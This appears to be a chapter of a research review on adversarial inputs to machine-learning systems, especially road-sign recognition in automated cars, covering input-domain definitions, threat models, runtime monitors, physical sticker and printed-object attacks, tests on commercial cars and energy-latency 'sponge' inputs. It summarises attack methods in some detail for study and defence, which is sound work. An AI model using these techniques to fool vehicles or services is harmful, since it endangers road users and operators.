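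Ashmore and colleagues sort inputs by the circumstances in which the model may receive them. This is useful because the remedy for a bad input depends on its cause. For example, a faulty camera and unexpectedly thick fog can both blur a car's pictures. If the camera is at fault, the Safety Critical Systems Club suggests that the system monitor the camera and, when it fails, use the last good picture or another sensor. If fog is the cause, the engineers can collect more foggy pictures for training or keep the car off the road in fog. If somebody has smeared grease on the lens, more training pictures or a lens cover might help, but the attacker may then try something else.

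Ashmore and colleagues define four sets:

- The input domain, I, contains every input that the model can accept.
- The operational domain, O, contains the inputs that the model may be expected to receive when people use it within its intended operational domain.
- The failure domain, F, contains the inputs that the model may receive if there are failures elsewhere in the system.
- The adversarial domain, A, contains the inputs that the model may receive if an adversary is attacking it.

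The software alone determines I. If the software takes whole numbers from 0 to 255, then every grid of such numbers is in I, whether or not it looks like anything. If the software takes decimal numbers, I may also include values far outside the normal range and "not a number", a value that computers use for the result of dividing zero by zero.

Ashmore and colleagues distinguish O from F with the example of a camera lens. A picture taken with a fly on the lens belongs to O because the fly is part of the environment. A picture taken through a cracked lens belongs to F because the lens is part of the system.

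A includes the small-perturbation adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues found, as well as what the 2019 paper calls "more general cyber-related attacks". Ashmore and colleagues mention inputs crafted to cause a "not a number" error, which may be unrelated to the label.

But A is still a set of inputs, and some attacks don't need an unusual input. The Safety Critical Systems Club has a separate safety objective for adversaries, which also covers people who tamper with the training data, a ready-made network or a software library. Such tampering changes the model or the software around it, and involves A only when the attacker exploits the change, for instance by showing the camera a mark that the altered network responds to.

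### Whether attacks are part of normal operation

Ashmore worked at Dstl, and Dstl's guide of 2021 uses the same four domains. It cites the journal version of the survey, by Paterson, Calinescu and Ashmore (2021). However, Dstl arranges the domains differently from the 2019 paper:

$$\text{2019 paper: } O,\,F,\,A\subset I \qquad\qquad \text{Dstl: } F,\,A\subset O\subset I$$

In the 2019 paper, the failure domain (F) and the adversarial domain (A) must lie within the input domain (I) but can extend outside the operational domain (O). Dstl includes both in the operational domain, so pictures from a broken camera or an attacker count as inputs to be expected in use. Dstl's remark about the school bus comes from the same list of domains.

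The difference affects what an assurance case claims. Dstl holds that developers should understand the desired behaviour for every input in the operational domain. If A is part of O, they have to decide what the car should do when a sign carries a misleading sticker or when an intruder replaces the camera's picture with static. A claim that the car is safe in its operational domain then also covers attacks. Under the 2019 definitions, a developer could meet every requirement for O without claiming anything about safety under attack, unless the attack produced a picture that was in O anyway. The same claim could mean very different things in two assurance cases, so each case needs to state whether A is part of O.

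*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* distinguishes normal testing, which examines typical behaviour, from robustness testing, which tries to provoke misbehaviour. Normal testing concentrates on O but can include parts of F and A. Robustness testing draws on the whole of I. If A lies inside O, attacks become part of normal testing.

This can make a single error rate misleading. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of ordinary pictures and every attacked one. Its error rate would be about 2% on a test set of 9,900 ordinary and 100 attacked pictures, but 10.9% on one of 9,000 ordinary and 1,000 attacked pictures. Nobody knows what mixture the classifier will be given in use. Dstl's advice to consider each domain in turn avoids the problem because it gives a separate result for attacks.

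Engineers can choose between the two arrangements for failures. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes an aircraft system's operating conditions with three groups of parameters. Environmental parameters include the weather and the brightness of the picture, and operational parameters include altitude and speed. System health parameters specify whether the system must work only when everything is working or also when a sensor has failed. A designer who requires the system to work with a failed sensor has put that part of F inside O.

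None of the three groups covers attacks. An attacked picture can have normal brightness, come from a working camera and show a runway from a permitted altitude, and so satisfy every parameter on the list. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that satisfy the listed parameters but that the engineers would have excluded if they had described the domain more fully. An attacked picture is a novelty if the engineers had only untampered pictures in mind. But adding "nobody has tampered with the picture" to the list would help only if the system could check it.

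A third arrangement comes from research on monitors, which are programs that watch a model while it is running and reject inputs or answers that look unsafe. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort dangerous inputs into three kinds:

- inputs outside the operational design domain;
- inputs inside it that differ from the training data;
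- "in-distribution errors", which resemble the training data but which the model still gets wrong.

They cite adversarial attacks as a known source of in-distribution errors. This places an attacked picture in the region where the model ought to be most reliable, whereas Dstl counts it only as part of normal operation.

The choice of category determines which monitor should catch an attack. Dario and colleagues built three monitors for a model that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The first checks the aircraft's position and angle. The second measures four properties of the picture, including brightness and colour saturation, and rejects extreme values. The third compares numbers the network computes internally from the picture with those that accompanied correct detections.

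Changing each colour value by a level or two wouldn't affect the aircraft's position and would hardly affect the picture's overall brightness. That leaves the monitor inside the network, and Dario and colleagues assign adversarial attacks to monitors of this type. But they tested the monitors only on unaltered pictures and on pictures with added fog, blur, brightness or noise, so their experiment doesn't show that such a monitor would catch an attack.

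This placement depends on a narrow definition of attack. Dario and colleagues define adversarial attacks as inputs made to mislead a model while remaining imperceptible to people, as in the ostrich example. Even then, "in-distribution" is only loosely accurate if, as Tanay and Griffin argue, such a perturbation moves an image slightly outside the set of real photographs. A larger attack may belong to either of the other two kinds. Static from an intruder is outside the operational design domain, and a strange object left on the runway may be unlike anything in the training data.

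### The same picture from different causes

Suppose that a certain sticker, at a certain spot on a stop sign, makes a car's classifier classify the sign as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour. A child happens to put the sticker there. On another day, an attacker puts an identical sticker in the same place on an identical sign, and the camera records the same pixel values as before.

The child's sticker is an environmental effect, like the fly on the lens. Designers of a car for real streets should expect stickers on signs, so the picture is in O. An attacker may produce the same picture, so it is also in A. Nobody could tell from the pixels who put the sticker there, but the picture belongs to both sets either way, because the sets contain what the model *may* receive. Dstl allows an input to fall into more than one domain.

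The two cases do differ in how often the error is likely to happen. Suppose only one position in 10,000 has this effect. A child who chooses positions at random will find it once in 10,000 attempts on average. An attacker can try positions on a similar network until one works, then use it on the real network, since attacks often transfer between networks. An engineer could reasonably treat the picture as a rare accident when testing O, but not when testing A.

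The Safety Critical Systems Club defines an adversary as someone who deliberately aims to cause harm by exploiting a system's autonomy or the technology behind it. This definition would exclude a teenager who applies the sticker just to see whether it fools passing cars. Dstl's list of people to guard against is wider and includes "inquisitive hobbyists", who may do harm without meaning to. The wider list is the safer choice for defining A, because the teenager's sticker is as dangerous as the attacker's and the same preparation covers both.

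The pictures produced by sun glare and by lasers overlap only in part. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives a sample requirement for a vehicle that has to drive at all times of day. The vehicle's developers should gather pictures in sunlight, under cloud, by headlights on rural roads and under urban street lighting. Glare from a low sun, which can turn part of a picture white, is therefore in O. A laser pointed at the camera might produce an identical picture, but it could also produce a green spot at midnight, which sunlight could not. Under the 2019 definitions, the picture with the green spot is in A and probably not in O. If the laser damages the sensor, the pictures that follow are in F too.

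Information from outside the picture can sometimes distinguish the causes. A car with a clock and a map can calculate where the sun is, so it can flag a white patch as suspicious if it appears on the side away from the sun or after dark. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* accordingly recommends monitoring the environment as well as the model's inputs.

The car's safest response may also depend on what blinded the camera. The car might treat the white patch as a camera failure and stop. Dstl points out that a stationary vehicle may be safe in a parking space but not in the middle lane of a motorway or on a level crossing. A person with a laser can deliberately blind the camera in one of these dangerous places, whereas sun glare would only occur there by chance.

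In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid show a photograph of street art on a building that YOLOv5, a program that finds and names objects in pictures, reported as a bus. If a mural were a realistic painting of a bus, whether "bus" was a mistake would depend on what the answer was for. Someone searching a photo collection for buses might want the mural, but a car that brakes for it has reacted to a vehicle that isn't there.

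The picture of the painted bus is in O if the painter only wanted to decorate a wall, since cars drive past murals, but it is in A if the painter wanted to make cars brake, since that is an attack. The definition of A does not require an original picture, a small change or a peculiarity of one network. A person who glanced at a photograph of the mural might also mistake the painted bus for a real one. The remedy probably lies outside the picture again, for example in a sensor that measures distance and detects a flat wall.

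Ryan and McDermid use the street art to argue that a trained model may fail in places that a human description of its domain doesn't suggest. Engineers describe the domain in terms such as road layouts and weather, whereas the model works with arrays of numbers. They mention the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, where an automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle, although nobody had attacked the car. They propose that engineers probe a model to find out where it works, though they aren't sure how feasible this is. Such probing would complement the four domains, which describe the inputs a model may receive but not how it will respond to them.

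Even an ordinary picture can be in A. An attacker with access to the camera's cable could replay a picture of an empty road while somebody is crossing. The classifier would label the picture correctly, and the car would drive on. A faulty camera that keeps sending an old picture would have the same effect, so the picture of the empty road is in O, F and A at once.

### How access determines the extent of the domain

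Since A contains whatever an adversary may cause the model to receive, its extent depends on what the adversary is able to do. Let s be a situation in which the system may find itself, and let a be an action open to the adversary. Let g stand for everything between the world and the model, including the lens, the sensor, the cable and the software that prepares the picture. Then g(s, a) is the input that reaches the model, and

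$$A=\{\,g(s,a)\;:\; s \text{ may occur and } a \text{ is open to the adversary}\,\}$$

An adversary who can write directly to the model's digital input can send any array of numbers the software accepts, so A equals I. A then contains all the static as well as every ordinary photograph.

Full access of this kind is a problem for Dstl's arrangement, which places A inside O and O inside I. If A equals I, all three are the same set. The operational domain would then include all the inputs that Dstl calls nonsensical, and developers would have to decide what should happen for each. They could simply decide to reject the picture and bring the car to a safe stop, but a classifier with no "none of these" class can't reject anything, so another part of the system would have to reject the picture.

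The ostrich notion assumes a much more restricted adversary, who starts from a given picture and may change it only slightly. If each pixel in a 256 by 256 greyscale picture can change by at most one brightness level, each has at most 3 possible values. The number of pictures within reach then has up to 31,269 digits, compared with 157,827 digits for I. That is still far too many to test one by one, but it is a tiny share of what an adversary with full access could send. A real adversary may or may not have a reason to stay within this limit.

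An adversary who can change only the scene in front of the camera can put up a sticker, paint a wall or point a laser, but the result has to pass through the lens and the sensor. The lens spreads light from each point over neighbouring pixels, the sensor adds noise, and a sticker's apparent size and angle change as the car approaches. The adversary can therefore make large changes easily but can't set each pixel to an exact value. Holding a screen in front of the lens would give them more control, though still not over every pixel value.

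A perturbation that must change every value by exactly one or two levels may be impossible to produce in this way. So although the adversarial domain is the wider concept, a particular system's adversarial domain need not contain every picture of the ostrich kind. If an adversary can alter only the scene, A may exclude most of the pictures in a standard robustness test and include stickers, murals and laser spots that the test leaves out.

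Engineers can make A smaller without retraining the model. If they secure the cable between the camera and the computer, an adversary who could previously send anything can send only what the camera can record. Conversely, a flaw in the car's software that lets an intruder write to the model's input expands A to the whole of I, even though the model and the road haven't changed. The same classifier can also have different adversarial domains in a car and on a website that accepts uploaded pictures. An assurance case therefore has to state in its threat model what access it assumes the adversary has.

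Another approach is to check inputs before they reach the model. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) includes a requirement that the software preparing the inputs, or the system's design more generally, ensure that a trained component receives only inputs from its defined domain. A perfect check would keep A inside O, and Dstl's arrangement would then hold by design. This is partly achievable for failures. Ashmore and colleagues note that a system may withhold pictures taken by a camera that has failed its built-in test, which removes those pictures from F.

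How well such a check works depends on what the system can measure. In an example from Kaakai and colleagues, engineers have too little data on take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above, even though the surrounding component must work down to 1,300 feet below sea level. An altimeter reading is enough to identify the inputs that the model should not receive. No comparable instrument can detect whether someone has altered a picture, and the altered school bus would pass any check on brightness, sharpness or whether the picture looks like a street.

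A also differs from the set of adversarial examples because it includes failed attacks. If an attacker submits an altered picture and the model labels it correctly, the picture is in A but isn't an adversarial example for that model. Retraining the model can therefore change which pictures are adversarial examples without changing A, as long as the software accepts the same inputs and the adversary has the same access.

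| | Ostrich notion | Adversarial domain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting input | A picture that the model classifies correctly | None required: the adversary may alter a picture, replace it or choose an ordinary one |
| Size of change | No larger than a stated limit | Limited only by the adversary's access |
| True label | Stays the same | May stay the same, change or not exist |
| Failure sought | A different label | Any misbehaviour, and the attempt may fail |
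| Dependence on a particular model | The model has to give the wrong answer | Depends on what the software accepts and what the adversary can reach, not on the model's answers |

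## Whether an attacker needs the change to be invisible

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Goodfellow and three colleagues argued that attackers have little reason to limit themselves to slight changes to pictures. If that is right, engineers can't concentrate on inputs like the altered school bus picture and ignore the rest of the adversarial domain.

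They reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Attackers want a result, such as a crashed car or a delivered advertisement, and they use the cheapest input that produces it.
2. Few real situations oblige an attacker to start from a given image and change it so slightly that nobody can tell.
3. The small-perturbation rule therefore seldom describes a real attack.
4. A defence against small perturbations alone is therefore weak evidence that a system is secure.

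In nearly all of the more than fifty papers on defences that were criticised, the attacker receives a randomly drawn image and may change it by no more than a fixed limit in some norm. Many of the papers cited security as the motivation, but few described a real system that somebody might attack this way.

### Cheaper ways to cause a crash

The usual example in those papers was a stop sign altered so slightly that people notice nothing but an automated car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues asked what someone who wanted cars to crash at a junction would do. Computing a subtle perturbation takes expertise, and the result may not work on the car's own model. The attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no expertise and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers of automated cars already have to plan for missing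 signs.

A fallen sign has drawbacks for the attacker, though, because human drivers notice it too and somebody will soon put it back up. A sign that people can still read might stay in place for weeks and mislead only automated cars. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny. But this only gives the attacker a reason to avoid suspicion, and ordinary graffiti on a sign does that even though everyone can see it.

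Their other cases involve people who check the machine's work. Some researchers had imagined a number plate that traffic cameras misread. A driver who contests the resulting ticket gets a human review, but a spray that overexposes the photograph would defeat human reviewers too. Others had imagined a cheque that a cash machine reads as a larger amount, but a bank clerk who compares the picture with the payment would reverse it. At a checkpoint with a guard, a good mask is better than patterned glasses that fool only the face-recognition system.

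The researchers looked for a real product or service that an attacker could exploit only with an undetectable change, and found none. They acknowledge that an example may still turn up, but the burden of finding one seems to lie with those who call invisible changes a security threat.

### Five limits on what an attacker may submit

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and is able to change. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers who need a particular wrong answer from those who are content with any. They also separate attackers who know the model's parameters from those who can only submit inputs and see the answers, perhaps a limited number of times. Their main contribution is a list of five limits on the input, from the tightest to the loosest:

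- **Indistinguishable perturbation.** The attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that a person could not detect, even by comparing the two versions. The altered school bus is an example from research.
- **Content-preserving perturbation.** The attacker receives an input and may change it in any way that keeps its content. Somebody who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past a copyright detector, but the viewers will put up with odd cropping or a wide border.
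- **Non-suspicious input.** The attacker may submit anything that a person would take for a genuine input. People banned from a building might have to pass face-recognition cameras while guards watch for covered faces. Any disguise that looks like a real face will do.
- **Content-constrained input.** The attacker may submit anything that carries a certain payload. A spam message has to deliver its advertisement, and malware has to run.
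- **Unconstrained input.** The attacker may submit anything at all. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can hold any object up to its face-recognition camera.

The people around the system often determine which limit applies. Viewers of the boxing match are on the attacker's side. If the guards go home, the banned visitors no longer need to look like anyone, and their attack becomes unconstrained. When somebody posts an intimate picture to harass the person in it, other users may be neutral, but the picture has to remain recognisable for the harassment to work.

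It also matters whether the attacker or the defender acts first. Developers of a spam filter can collect this week's spam and retrain the filter on it, which is much easier than building a filter in advance that will work against every possible message. Most of the defence papers assumed the harder task, in which the defender acts first and the attacker then studies the finished model.

Physical limits are a separate matter. The thief with the phone may show the camera anything, but has to make the object first.

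### Moving cameras and a printed turtle

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that altered road signs would rarely mislead a car, because its camera sees each sign from many distances and angles. They altered pictures of stop signs to fool the object detector YOLO, printed them on A4 paper, and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to a few metres from a full-size sign.

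At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by an attack that used repeated gradient steps. At 1.5 metres it found 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect, but YOLO was already missing most of the unaltered signs at that distance, which left little room for the attack to reduce detection. Another set of signs, made with the fast gradient sign method against a separate sign classifier, showed the opposite pattern. YOLO found 47% of these at 0.5 metres but only 7% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues suggest that the coarser patterns on these signs were easier to see from far away. The experiment shows that a perturbation designed for one view often fails in another, but it leaves open whether an attacker could design one that works in many.

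Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that an attacker can. Their method, expectation over transformation, resembles the 2013 search but averages over many views of the object:

$$\max_{x'}\;\text{average over } t \text{ of }\big[\log P(l\mid t(x'))-\lambda\,d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

Here x is the original colouring of the object's surface, x′ is the altered colouring, and t turns a colouring into a picture with a particular distance, angle, lighting and camera noise. P is the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's label l. The function d measures how different the two versions look in the same view, and λ sets how much that difference counts. At each step, the program renders the object in 40 views, calculates how each colour on its surface affects the average over those views, and adjusts the colours slightly. It also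 varies the colours at random during the search, because 3D printers reproduce them inaccurately.

Researchers printed a turtle that they wanted Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, to label "rifle", and a baseball that they wanted it to label "espresso". They took 100 photographs of each from different positions. Inception-v3 labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59, gave another wrong label in 31 and was right in 10. It classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly.

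Two printed objects are a small sample, but the researchers also simulated 200 combinations of object and target label. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of views, so changing the viewpoint does not generally protect a classifier. The attack did require full access to the classifier, and a wider range of views generally required a larger, more visible perturbation. Some of the altered objects and images looked the same as the originals, while others were noticeably different.

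### Stickers on stop signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) applied a similar idea to road signs, using both real photographs and simulated changes. To find where the classifier was most sensitive, they first let the perturbation cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. They then confined the changes to those areas and printed them as black and white stickers. One set imitated graffiti of the words "love" and "hate", and another looked like abstract art. They also tried covering the sign with a poster that looked like a faded stop sign.

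The researchers attacked two sign classifiers they had built themselves. LISA-CNN recognised 17 American signs with 91% accuracy, and GTSRB-CNN, trained mostly on German signs, reached 95.7%. In the stationary tests, they photographed the sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and up to 60 degrees to the side. In the driving tests, a phone camera in a car filmed the sign from about 250 feet (76 metres) at up to 20 miles per hour, and the classifier labelled every tenth frame.

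The researchers had cropped each picture around the sign by hand. When they cropped them less precisely, the abstract stickers produced the intended speed limit only 70% of the time with LISA-CNN and 60% with GTSRB-CNN, though at least 90% of the answers were still wrong. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected that a car has to find the sign before it can read it. They ran the published videos through the object detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

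A detector draws its own box around a sign, usually a little off-centre, so the pattern shifts within the box from frame to frame. Its input also includes the surroundings and has more pixels than the 32 by 32 images these classifiers received. Lu and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet produced a physical pattern that fooled a detector, though they didn't rule one out.

That changed within two months, when Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, used large perturbations to make physical objects that fooled both programs. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) adapted their stickers in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. During the search, they moved and rotated the sign at random and minimised the highest probability that YOLO v2 gave to a stop sign anywhere in the scene. They then filmed the stickered sign while approaching it from 30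 feet (9 metres).

| Model | Test | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN (classifier) | Stationary | 100% | 100% abstract, 66.7% graffiti |
| LISA-CNN (classifier) | From a moving car | 100% | 84.8% abstract |
| GTSRB-CNN (classifier) | Stationary | not given | 80% abstract |
| GTSRB-CNN (classifier) | From a moving car | not given | 87.5% abstract |
| YOLO v2 (detector) | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
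| YOLO v2 (detector) | Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | Indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | Outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

For the classifiers, the table gives the share of pictures labelled with the speed limit the attacker chose, and for the detectors, the share of frames in which they found no stop sign. The paper on detectors gives no figure for an unaltered sign, so the detectors may have missed some of the signs even without the attack. The researchers designed the signs for YOLO v2. Outdoors, the figure for stickers fell from 63.5% on that model to 18.9% on another, which shows that a sticker attack can be much less effective on a model it wasn't designed for.

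None of these attacks needed an invisible change. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a perturbation must be strong enough for a camera to record. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, a 2022 survey, gives the same reason for the large perturbations in attacks on detectors, and adds that changes to a sign are easy to notice because signs have plain designs. *ShapeShifter* (2018), which describes stop signs that fool Faster R-CNN, says that people would probably notice the changes but still recognise a stop sign.

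Gilmer and colleagues would call these changes content-preserving, and the graffiti stickers an attempt at a non-suspicious change. These examples support the second premise better than the failed search for a counterexample does. An attacker who can alter only the scene usually doesn't need an invisible change and would also have trouble making one work.

### Tests on commercial cars

Attacks that work on research models may not work on the cars people buy. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving, and the 2022 survey describes road markings that led Tesla's Autopilot into the oncoming lane. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested several commercial systems in the same way in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024).

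The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four come from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs; one did both. The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, because nobody had released the original code. They designed each attack against two publicly available detectors and hoped it would transfer to the cars.

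This gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute detector. For each, they drove towards the sign three times at 5 miles per hour from about 50 metres away, on an empty rooftop car park in the sun. The car displayed the sign correctly every time in 28 combinations, and the attack succeeded every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models in the original papers.

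The average is a misleading estimate of risk because both successes hid a stop sign from the same car, and an attacker can choose the car and the sticker. They could rent a popular model, try stickers on it in a car park as the researchers did, and use the one that works. Two existing attacks worked on the vulnerable car in all three attempts, and that result matters more to its owners than the average.

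Wang and colleagues attribute many of the failures to a feature they call spatial memorisation. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. Such a car needs to recognise a sign only once during its approach, so an attacker has to fool it the whole way to hide a sign, but only once to make it see one that isn't there.

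Suppose the approach consists of m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack works in stretch i with probability f_i. Wang and colleagues estimate the chance of success over the whole approach as

$$\text{hiding: } f_1f_2\cdots f_m \qquad\qquad \text{faking: } 1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_m)$$

If there are five stretches and an attack has a 50% chance of working in each, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and faking about 97%. An average over frames would give 50% for both. The difference is also large for real attacks. With full access to the detector, the method of Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated success rate over a whole approach was only 6.6%. It worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, where the detector had another chance to detect the sign. For a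 published attack that creates a false stop sign, the estimate was 87.6% with full access and 64.2% after transfer to other detectors.

These estimates assume that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next, which is doubtful when the same sticker is in view throughout. Memorisation can't explain all the failures, because one of the four cars did not keep the sign in memory once it was out of sight, and all six attacks failed on that car too. The researchers say they don't know why some systems are more vulnerable than others, because they could not inspect the systems' internals.

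The 6.67% figure covers only attacks that hide a sign. The researchers calculated that a false sign should fool a car with spatial memorisation much more easily, but they did not test one on the cars. The results therefore give some reassurance about hidden stop signs but very little about false ones. They also fit the argument that attackers have easier options, because even clearly visible stickers usually failed, whereas a removed sign is missing for every car.

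### Attacks that people have seen in use

Research on attacks outside the laboratory mostly concerns spam, piracy and fraud. Gilmer and colleagues describe pirates who evade copyright detection by cropping a film, filming it off a television screen or, in one reported case on YouTube, hiding it inside a 360-degree video. Spammers put their text into images designed from scratch to confuse filters. Neither group tries to stay close to an original under any norm.

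People without technical training can do the same for fun. Users of Not Hotdog, an app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, posted pictures online that fooled it, including one of a dachshund in a hot dog costume. Some showed ordinary objects, such as a granola bar or a traffic cone, with little or no staging.

Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry wrote the 2023 paper "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to carry out a real attack. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that they looked for evasion in a working detector of phishing webpages, which imitate genuine sites to steal passwords. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on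 ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese for the same conclusion about network intrusion detectors. Outsiders cannot see such a detector's gradients and usually cannot query it, so simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* reviews a few more technical cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, including both real incidents and tests by researchers. In one, the attackers trained a substitute for a detector made by the security company Proofpoint and used it to design inputs that would evade the original. In another, they used something closer to brute force. Attackers usually start by finding a way to submit as many inputs as they like and see the model's responses.

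The absence of known gradient attacks is weaker evidence than it looks that attackers don't use them. A company that finds a message its filter missed can see the message but not how the sender designed it. Attacks that nobody notices never enter the record, and slight perturbations would be among the hardest to notice, so the record probably overrepresents crude attacks. Although it can't rule out subtle attacks, it does show that crude ones are common and work, which is enough for the first premise.

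An attacker could also make small changes without computing the gradients that Apruzzese and colleagues were looking for. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could instead choose changes at random, keep the best and repeat.

### What the small limit is good for

Researchers who allow only small perturbations can defend this limit as precise, so two teams can test the same model under the same rule and automate the test. Gilmer and colleagues grant these advantages, and report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended small perturbations as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to other problems.

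*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers applying the same rule had tested new attacks with different settings and amounts of computation, which made the results over-optimistic and sometimes biased towards one attack. A shared benchmark can correct this only because the rule is exact enough to standardise.

The most important argument for the narrow notion is that a model that fails under small changes is unlikely to withstand an attacker who has more freedom. An attacker who may submit any picture can still submit a slightly altered photograph, so the extra freedom can only help. Gilmer and colleagues use the same logic when they say that if a defence appears to work better against a stronger attacker, its testing must be faulty.

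This argument holds only if the less restricted attacker can also make the small change. Someone uploading files to a website can do that, but it usually isn't possible with stickers. A sign-reading model might fail every test with small digital perturbations and still be hard to fool from the roadside. Most combinations in the commercial tests were hard to fool that way, but those systems are closed, so nobody knows how they would perform on the digital test.

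A classifier can pass the test and still fail against attackers with fewer restrictions. Gilmer and colleagues showed this on what was then the best defended classifier for MNIST digits, which had been trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel. They altered only the background, leaving every pixel within two steps of the bright strokes untouched, so anyone could still read the digit. The classifier got every altered digit wrong. In a simpler attack, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle and tried again if the classifier still answered correctly. For half of the digits, this caused an error within six attempts, and it used no knowledge of the model.

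An attacker can submit unaltered pictures and hope that the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small perturbations increase the number of mistakes on such pictures, which makes this attack easier, so the paper concludes that one should presume such a model to be less secure. Goodfellow, one of its authors, dissented in a separate subsection. He argued that the number of errors a model makes matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them to other models. The fast gradient sign method finds an error near almost any image in one calculation.

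His point is strong when failed attempts are punished. Suppose a social media site's filter wrongly accepts 1% of prohibited pictures, and the site bans anyone whose upload it rejects. An attacker who submits an unaltered picture has a 99% chance of being banned. One who uses a substitute model to prepare a perturbation may do far better on the first attempt. But the change could be any size, as long as the picture kept its content.

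The evidence therefore favours Gilmer and colleagues on how attackers behave, but their critics on the value of a failed test, at least where attackers control the pixels. A slightly perturbed image is one of many inputs an attacker could send to an upload filter, so a filter that fails on it has an exploitable weakness. For a car with secure wiring, engineers would learn more by testing the whole vehicle with stickers, posters and false signs.

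## Inputs that attack something other than the label

A sticker on a stop sign succeeds as an attack when a car misreads the sign or misses it. An attacker can also try to make the car fail by delaying a correct answer or preventing any answer. The Safety Critical Systems Club distinguishes an algorithm, such as the function a network has learned, from a computation, which also includes the supporting software and hardware. The ostrich pictures exploit a weakness in the algorithm, while other inputs exploit the supporting software or hardware. The adversarial domain includes both kinds, because it is defined only by what the model may receive when someone attacks it.

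### Inputs that take too long to process

A network can use very different amounts of time and energy on two inputs of the same size. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) searched for inputs that are slow or energy-intensive to process. Their program starts with a pool of random inputs and measures how long each takes or how much energy it uses. It keeps the top tenth by that measure, then combines and alters those to make the next pool. The attacker needs no gradients, only a way to time the answers.

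Translation programs proved especially vulnerable. They split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and run the network again for every token of the translation. A common vocabulary splits "Athazagoraphobia" into four tokens, but one typing mistake raises that to seven. Sponge text contains as many tokens as possible and also triggers a long translation. One English-to-German model took 24 times as long to process sponge text as ordinary text of the same length, but only 1.5 times as long to process random characters.

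The researchers also attacked Microsoft's online translator with 50-character inputs. The response time rose from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. The 6 seconds are more informative than the 6,000-fold increase, since a tiny starting value can make a ratio large, as Gu, Gao and colleagues caution in their survey of such attacks, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026).

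ReLU neurons often output zero, and some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Shumailov and colleagues used L-BFGS, the routine from the 2013 ostrich search, to find pictures that raise the neurons' outputs, leaving fewer zeros to skip. They describe the effect as less pronounced on image models than on language models. According to Gu and colleagues, a later study couldn't reproduce it and measured an energy increase of about 3% at most. An attacker may not need a search, since *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) connects the same loss of zeros with plain, uniform surfaces.

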